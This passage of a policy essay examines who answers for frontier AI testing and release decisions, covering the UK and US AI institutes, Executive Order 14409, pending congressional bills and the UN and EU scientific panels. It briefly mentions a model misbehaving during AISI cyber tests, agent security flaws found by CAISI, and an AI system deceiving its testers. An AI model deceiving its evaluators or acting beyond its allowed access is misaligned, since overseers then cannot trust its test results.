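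AISI published its account a week later, on 4 August. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and reconsider how it designed them. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most testing. Three weeks later it published an analysis of why one of the models had behaved as it did.

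The institute could have tried to blame the developers whose models it was testing, but acknowledged that it had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Since it sits inside a department, ministers can impose consequences on its leaders, and Parliament can question those ministers. A body that cannot decide on a model's release can therefore still be held accountable for its own conduct. Italy's Supreme Court similarly held that the L'Aquila scientists had to answer for the quality of their advice.

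### A US institute with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It worked closely with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The British institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an April 2024 agreement to test models jointly, followed by joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

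In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order.

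The renamed center has a small budget and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The center hired a director in April who left within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the center.

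CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved and that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

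Both could happen, but the informal reporting line makes it harder to know who is responsible for CAISSI's work. Formally, its staff answer to the Commerce Department. If a White House official softened a report, the commerce secretary might never learn of it, and Congress would not know whom to question. While the reports are unpublished, outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the government or a developer says they found.

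### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the government may review a model:

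1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
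4. The developer and the government together choose partners who will get early access.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, even if the public release comes later. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March and release it to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. After the 30 days, the developer does not have to wait for the government's approval. Section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

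CAISSI has no named role in this process. The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security had to design it within 60 days, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the head of CAISSI's parent institute. The NSA director is clearly responsible for deciding whether a model is covered. But the order does not name the official who must judge the results of a review or explain what the government concluded, so the problem of many hands could arise.

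The government completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but proposes a public measure of computing power or capability so that developers know whether the government is reviewing them. It says the order leaves an "accountability vacuum".

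### Whether voluntary review works as licensing

Several commentators think the US already has a licensing system in all but name. Their main evidence is what the government did with particular models in June.

Soon after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the administration banned foreigners from using it, a move the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". The Center for American Progress describes the ban as an unprecedented use of export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. Export controls can cover foreigners inside the US as well as abroad, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have no practical way to comply except by withdrawing the model from everyone.

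Later that month, OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a few US companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The paper argues that events have confirmed an earlier prediction that the order would lead to involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress also calls the system "voluntary" in name only.

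CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It says Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted, and the final order was milder than an earlier version. Just Security argues that the government could not have required permits without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped it from trying.

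These views can be reconciled. The order itself is light-touch, and the government's power to withdraw Fable came from export control law that Congress had already passed. A developer who knows that officials have used that power once has good reason to agree to their next request. For example, if a company thinks that refusing a 30-day delay carries a 20% risk of a six-month ban, it can expect to lose an average of about 36 days by refusing, so it does better to accept the delay.

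A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria and must issue a decision that the applicant can challenge. But under the order, a developer may not know the threshold and has no right to sue the government for departing from the framework. The public cannot tell whether officials cleared a model, raised concerns that the developer ignored, or never finished reviewing it.

### Who might use the institutes as a shield

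Ministers, the institutes and developers could all use government testing to reduce the blame they receive. Each has made statements that could help them do so, though most of these statements have innocent explanations.

#### Ministers

In an October 2023 speech, shortly before AISI opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He also said that the UK would not rush to regulate, because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The institute let him show that the government was acting on AI without imposing rules on the companies. This was a political use of testing, but it is also reasonable to test models before regulating them.

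A minister who says that a model has been tested may make people think it is safer than it is. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous flaw, and the institute's tests find it in 60% of those models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and the tests miss 40. If the tests raise no false alarms, 940 models get a clean result, and about 4% of those have the flaw. If the minister says only that the institute tested a model, without giving the result, listeners have no reason to put the chance of a flaw below 10%.

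Testing can also expose ministers to more blame, so a politician who cared only about avoiding it might prefer not to know the results. The government set up AISI to "minimise surprise", so a minister who received its warning about a model could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger. An inquiry could use the record of what the institute found and when it told the minister.

Trump has mostly placed responsibility on the companies instead. In September 2026 he asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety agreement, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. If something goes wrong, he can say the companies broke their promise, though critics can reply that he chose to make the agreement voluntary.

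#### The institutes

AISI says it is not responsible for release decisions, which is correct because it has no power over them. The statement would also help protect it from blame after a disaster, but the government published it in 2023, before the institute had a record to defend. It appeared alongside a warning that tests might not reveal the limits of a system or prove that its safeguards work, which suggests that the institute was not seeking undeserved credit.

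The disclaimer would become misleading if AISI used it to avoid questions about the tests themselves. It did not do that after the July incident. It is harder to predict whether AISI would be equally open about a dangerous flaw its testers had missed, because that would be more embarrassing and the developer might want the details kept secret.

#### Developers

Companies cite government testing when they release models. When Anthropic announced the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said that the UK and US institutes had jointly tested the model. It also said that its own assessment of catastrophic risks had found its existing safety standard appropriate. Anthropic used the institutes' testing to support its case but presented the conclusion as its own.

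Developers also publish safety reports on their models, known as system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, includes findings from AISI's tests of whether the model behaved as its developers intended. The same month, OpenAI said CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, its software for carrying out tasks on a computer. Together, the weaknesses could have let an attacker take control of computers the software was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

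These statements make the companies look careful, and customers may give them too much credit for government testing. But the statements also disclose faults, which statements meant only to reassure would tend to leave out. None of them uses a government test to excuse a release that later caused harm, which would be much stronger evidence of blame-shifting.

Government involvement has also given a developer an explanation for holding a model back. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it wrote that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access. Foreign customers who wanted the model could reasonably direct some of their frustration at the US government. The constraint seems to have been real, so Anthropic may have been accurately describing who was responsible rather than trying to escape blame.

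### Expertise and access

The need for expertise explains why governments built the institutes at least as well as blame avoidance does. In 2023 a few private organisations, mostly the leading developers, carried out nearly all the testing of the most advanced models, and outsiders could not verify the results. The UK government argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The AI Security Institute gave a similar reason in October 2024. Testing whether a model could help to make a weapon, for example, may require information that no government would share with a company.

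Developers can be more open with these institutes than with a regulator, because the institutes help fix faults and have no power to punish companies for them. A developer that gives testers an unreleased model, sometimes with its safety filters turned off, is showing them the model's worst faults. If the testers could fine the company or delay its product, its lawyers would advise it to share as little as the law allowed.

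This explanation fits AISI's history of joint projects with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind quite well, but is less consistent with what happened in September 2026. That month, a White House request was enough to interrupt the access that voluntary cooperation was supposed to secure. Legal powers would not have solved the whole problem. Parliament could require tests before a company sells a model in the UK, but a company under pressure from Washington might then keep the model out of the UK.

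AISI's design is also some evidence against a blame motive. Ministers who wanted a body to blame would have had reason to make it look independent and give it a decision it could get wrong. The government instead put AISI inside a department and gave it no such decision. AISI can still provide reassurance, as the Southwood working party did over beef, but ministers would find it hard to say that it had let a dangerous model onto the market.

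Neither institute has a known equivalent of Guido Bertolaso's phone call before the L'Aquila meeting. No experiment has measured whether people blame a minister or a developer less when a harmful model has been through government tests. A blame motive is therefore possible but unsupported for both institutes, and their effect as shields is unknown. The White House's closer involvement with CAISI, together with the end of publication, deserves more suspicion, but it may suggest a wish to control embarrassing findings rather than to have somebody else to blame for them.

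### Who owns the release

By the test of authority, reasons and consequences, the company fairly clearly owns the decision to release a frontier model. Its executives have the authority. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, gave the company's leadership the final say on deployment after advice from an internal safety group. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assessed the risks, and a company that causes harm can face lawsuits and fines and lose customers.

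The duty to give reasons is weaker in the UK, where AISI's involvement depends on the developer's consent and no general law requires a developer to justify a release in advance. British users can read what a company publishes for California, but British ministers cannot demand more. This leaves a gap in accountability, even though it is clear who decided on the release.

Politicians are responsible for the separate decision to leave releases to companies. Ministers and members of Congress can propose a different arrangement, and voters can remove them. Citing an institute's tests does not shift this responsibility, because the institute did not choose to lack power over releases.

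The US government's informal requests come closest to leaving no one responsible for a decision. Suppose a review delays a model that hospitals could have used to find weaknesses in their software, and attackers exploit one of those weaknesses in the meantime. The company can say that the government asked it to wait, and officials can say that the company was free to refuse. If the request was never published, outsiders may not be able to tell who made it or how much pressure they applied. The June export controls disrupted Anthropic far more than a request would have, but they made it clearer that the government had made the decision.

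### Bills that would let the government block a model

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to give the government a more explicit role in model releases. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

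| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

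Other bills would mainly improve the flow of information. Tech Policy Press mentions one that would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, and another that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

A regulator with the power to block models would be responsible for each decision to block one. Its responsibility for models it did not block would be less clear, because it could say that it had never endorsed them. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, every advanced model on the market would have official approval. After an accident, developers could cite that approval, and members of Congress could blame the regulator they had created, as Fiorina's model would predict.

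This difference could also affect how strict the regulator is. In an invented example, the regulator receives 1 unit of blame for stopping a safe model. If it must approve every release, it receives 10 units when an approved model causes harm, so it minimises its expected blame by refusing any model with more than about a 9% chance of causing harm. If it can only block releases, people might hold the company mainly responsible and give the regulator 4 units for failing to step in, so it would block a model only when the chance of harm was above 20%. The stricter rule would prevent more accidents but keep more useful models off the market.

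The SAFE AI Act would do the most to keep responsibility with the developer. Evaluators inside a company would know more about its models than AISI or CAISI can learn from brief voluntary access. But they might become too close to the people they were evaluating, and the company could argue in public that they had seen everything and raised no objection. Liability would make that argument less useful, because the company could still have to compensate people its model had harmed. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would make most of their release decisions under the present arrangements until mid-2028.

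## International and European scientific panels on AI

Governments have also asked panels of scientists to assess the risks and benefits of AI as a whole, whereas the testing institutes and the US bills deal with one model at a time. These panels mostly review other people's research. None can permit or forbid anything, though one in the European Union can send regulators a formal alert about a particular model.

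### Three panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The members write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others, where the panel presents its report.

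The International AI Safety Report, which "synthesizes scientific evidence and arguments" about the safety of general-purpose AI, is older than the UN panel. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces it in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* to a resolution by 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

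The EU's scientific panel of independent experts helps enforce the AI Act. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). Its 60 members serve two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

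| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Safety of general-purpose AI | General-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Members | 40, appointed by the General Assembly | Experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 60, appointed by the Commission |
| Output | Annual report and shorter briefs | Periodic report | Advice and formal alerts |
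| What others must do with it | Governments hear it at the Dialogue but need not reply | Nothing | The Commission may investigate after an alert |

### Informing without prescribing

The rule that a panel should inform policy without prescribing it is best known from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body in which scientists review climate research for governments. The scientists can say how far the world would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2°C, but not whether governments should choose that limit or which countries should make the cuts.

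Bengio defended the rule when the UN panel launched its first report on 1 July 2026. According to the UN transcript, he argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Ressa added that the rule made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

Having the panel describe risks without recommending policies also makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision. A minister given only a description of the risks must still choose a policy and justify it. If the panel recommended a particular law, a minister who passed it could claim to be following the science, as British ministers did during Covid-19.

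The rule can be frustrating. At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release, since the US government had just restored access to Fable 5 after blocking it. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. Another journalist objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science and that "it didn't work". Bengio answered that the UN had created the Dialogue for the political work, and that scientists could still campaign as individuals.

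The UN panel copied the IPCC's rule but not its relationship with governments. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains the difference in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, so each cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The UN panel doesn't need governments' approval for its summaries. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. More governments agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, although four of its 40 members work mainly for such firms in the US.

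The UN panel's independence from governments makes it faster and harder to censor, but also makes its findings easier for governments to disown. A government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily reject it soon afterwards. No government has approved the UN panel's report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

It is also hard for a panel to inform without prescribing, as Sheila Jasanoff's work on scientists who advise US regulators would lead one to expect. In the same report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that governments, scientists and developers need more sustained ways to talk to each other, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option". It also wrote that a global AI fund proposed by the secretary-general "may help". These are mild recommendations, and both would give the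 UN a larger role.

### A warning about late evidence

The panel's main warning is that policymakers face what it calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late".

A minister can cite evidence on employment to justify either acting or waiting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a US study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect. Bengio said at the launch that such studies take a year or two, during which AI continues to improve.

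The panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, this length would grow about three to eight times between annual reports and at least a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle.

When evidence of a danger is slow to arrive, whether a government should act without it depends partly on how much harm could occur in the meantime. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 units and would prevent a harm of 100 that has a 20% chance of happening. Waiting two years would show whether the danger is real. If half the harm would occur during those two years, a government that waits has a 20% chance of losing 60 units (50 in harm and 10 for the rule). That is an expected loss of 12, which is more than the 10 units the rule costs, so acting now is better. If only a quarter of the harm would occur in that time,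 the expected loss from waiting is 7, and waiting is better. Scientists can help to estimate these figures, but the government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that probably won't happen.

Better access to evidence would make the dilemma less severe. The panel wrote that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, so "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". It compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, but made no specific recommendation. It considered the dilemma serious but not insurmountable.

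### What governments did in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after the report came out. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The secretary-general, António Guterres, set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

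Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first in the consultations before the meeting. Most other groups put safety first. Governments came to the meeting with different aims. The US sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative wanted governments to start from scientific evidence they could trust to be independent, and cautioned against a "race to the bottom".

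The Dialogue ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement between governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence": AI holds promise but has wide-ranging implications, countries' unequal capacity requires investment, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. None of these points specifies which government must act or by when, so it would be hard for a government to break a promise on any of them.

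The report may still have influenced how the UN discusses AI. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among experts and officials later in July, in which several participants thought the report had extended the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantive that September.

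The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations at which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly can then review whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue. The panel's members therefore have some reason to avoid upsetting the governments they are supposed to inform, even though no government can edit their report.

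The International AI Safety Report has influenced some laws, although no one was required to respond to it. Participants in the July discussion said that the AI incident reporting rules in California's SB 53 drew on it. They also saw its categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) in Chinese AI law. In both cases, the lawmakers who borrowed from the report made the decisions and remain responsible for what they passed.

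### The EU panel's alerts

The EU panel can do something more pointed than publish a report. Under the AI Act, a "qualified alert" starts a process in which the Commission decides whether to act against a model:

1. Members of the panel prepare an alert. They can do so at any time on their own initiative, according to Springlex's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*.
2. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office with its reasons. It can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose model "poses a concrete risk", as the European Commission's *Article 90* puts it, or that the model meets the conditions for stricter rules on systemic risk.
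3. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states and decides whether to use its powers to assess the matter. The Act allows it to do so but does not oblige it to.
4. If it goes ahead, the Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model itself.
5. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

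The developer still decides whether to release the model, but the Commission is clearly responsible for deciding whether to intervene, because it has the authority to do so and EU courts can review what it does. The process is weakest at the third step, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish its reasons if it receives an alert and does nothing. By contrast, UK ministers must publish their reasons if they reject the carbon budget their climate advisers recommend.

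The Commission originally planned a larger role for alerts. MLex reported in July 2025 that the Commission intended to rely on them to investigate possible violations for a year, until its enforcement powers took effect. But it did not appoint the panel that would send them until ten months into that year.

No alert appears to have become public since then. This is only weak evidence that the panel has sent none, because alerts go to the AI Office and the Act does not require anyone to publish them. The panel was also only six months old at the start of December 2026.

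### Evidence in place of a choice

A critic could see the UN panel as a way for governments to postpone decisions while appearing to take AI seriously. Governments asked scientists for a report, met to discuss it, and agreed to meet again after the next one. Ministers sometimes hope that a public inquiry will delay decisions in the same way. An inquiry examines past harm, but delay over AI could allow new harm, as the panel warned.

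*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the neutral wording of the definition of AI in the panel's report protects those responsible. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The EU's AI Act kept the revised wording on objectives but described systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN panel defines AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or design.

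Salvaggio argues that such language directs attention to what a system can do and away from the people who built it that way, and that governments will repeat the omission in their policies. The language also conflicts with a statement elsewhere in the report that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions".

The criticism of the definition is fair. A reader who learns that an AI system deceived its testers may not think to ask who trained it, who tested it and who decided to sell it. But the rest of the report is less evasive. The panel wrote that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. It also wrote that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests.

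A definition also matters less than the duties lawmakers attach to it. The AI Act's definition does not mention human objectives either, but the Act imposes obligations on the companies that provide models. A government can therefore hold developers responsible under a fairly neutral definition, though such a definition would make it easier to forget to do so.

The report is vaguer about governments than about companies. It said that "traditional policymaking" had not kept pace and that most governments in advanced economies lacked the technical staff to understand rapid change. Any minister can agree with these statements without accepting fault. The vagueness is partly due to the rule against prescribing, because a panel cannot easily identify which governments failed without saying what they should have done.

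None of this shows that governments created the panel to avoid making decisions. Their dispute over its independence suggests that they expected its findings to matter. Better evidence of blame avoidance would be a minister citing the panel's next report as a reason to delay a promised law, or private messages as frank as Guido Bertolaso's phone call before the L'Aquila meeting. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU deferred the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by 16 months in summer 2026, but they do not connect the delay to either panel.

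### Removing the excuse of ignorance

Guterres took the opposite view of the report at its launch, saying "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called the report's findings "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

A warning can raise accountability because people blame politicians for harm that seems avoidable, and harm seems more avoidable if experts predicted it. Politicians often defend inaction by saying that the science was not yet clear. A government that received the July report will find this defence harder to use, because the panel, in describing the evidence dilemma, warned that clear evidence might come too late.

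However, Guterres's "we" covers every government, so a warning can be ignored without any particular government having to answer for it. The warnings are also broad. If a panel lists 50 risks and one leads to a disaster, a minister can reply that no government could have acted on all 50. The panel's warnings also won't cover military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from its work. An EU alert would be much harder to explain away, because it concerns one model and one suspected problem and goes to an office with the power to investigate.

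Earlier cases also show that politicians can survive a published warning for years. The warning in the Southwood report on mad cow disease did ministers serious political damage only after people had fallen ill.

Climate policy provides a better precedent for Guterres's view. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied partly on a 2007 IPCC report, which had given a range of 25% to 40% for developed countries. The report therefore helped a court hold a government to account, even though it did not prescribe any policy. But the judges could also cite governments' repeated endorsement of that range at climate conferences, and they could measure the state's conduct against a number. Governments have not endorsed the UN panel's findings on AI in this way, and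 few of those findings would give a court such a clear standard.

The strongest evidence for Guterres's view would come if, after a serious AI accident, a parliament, court or inquiry asked officials what they had done about the panel's warning and imposed consequences on those who had done nothing. Researchers could test part of the claim sooner by describing the same accident to three groups of people, telling one that no panel had warned of it, another that a panel had warned about AI in general, and the third that a panel had named the model. If the general warning barely increased blame on the government and the specific one increased it a lot, the EU panel's alerts would do more for accountability than the UN panel's reports.
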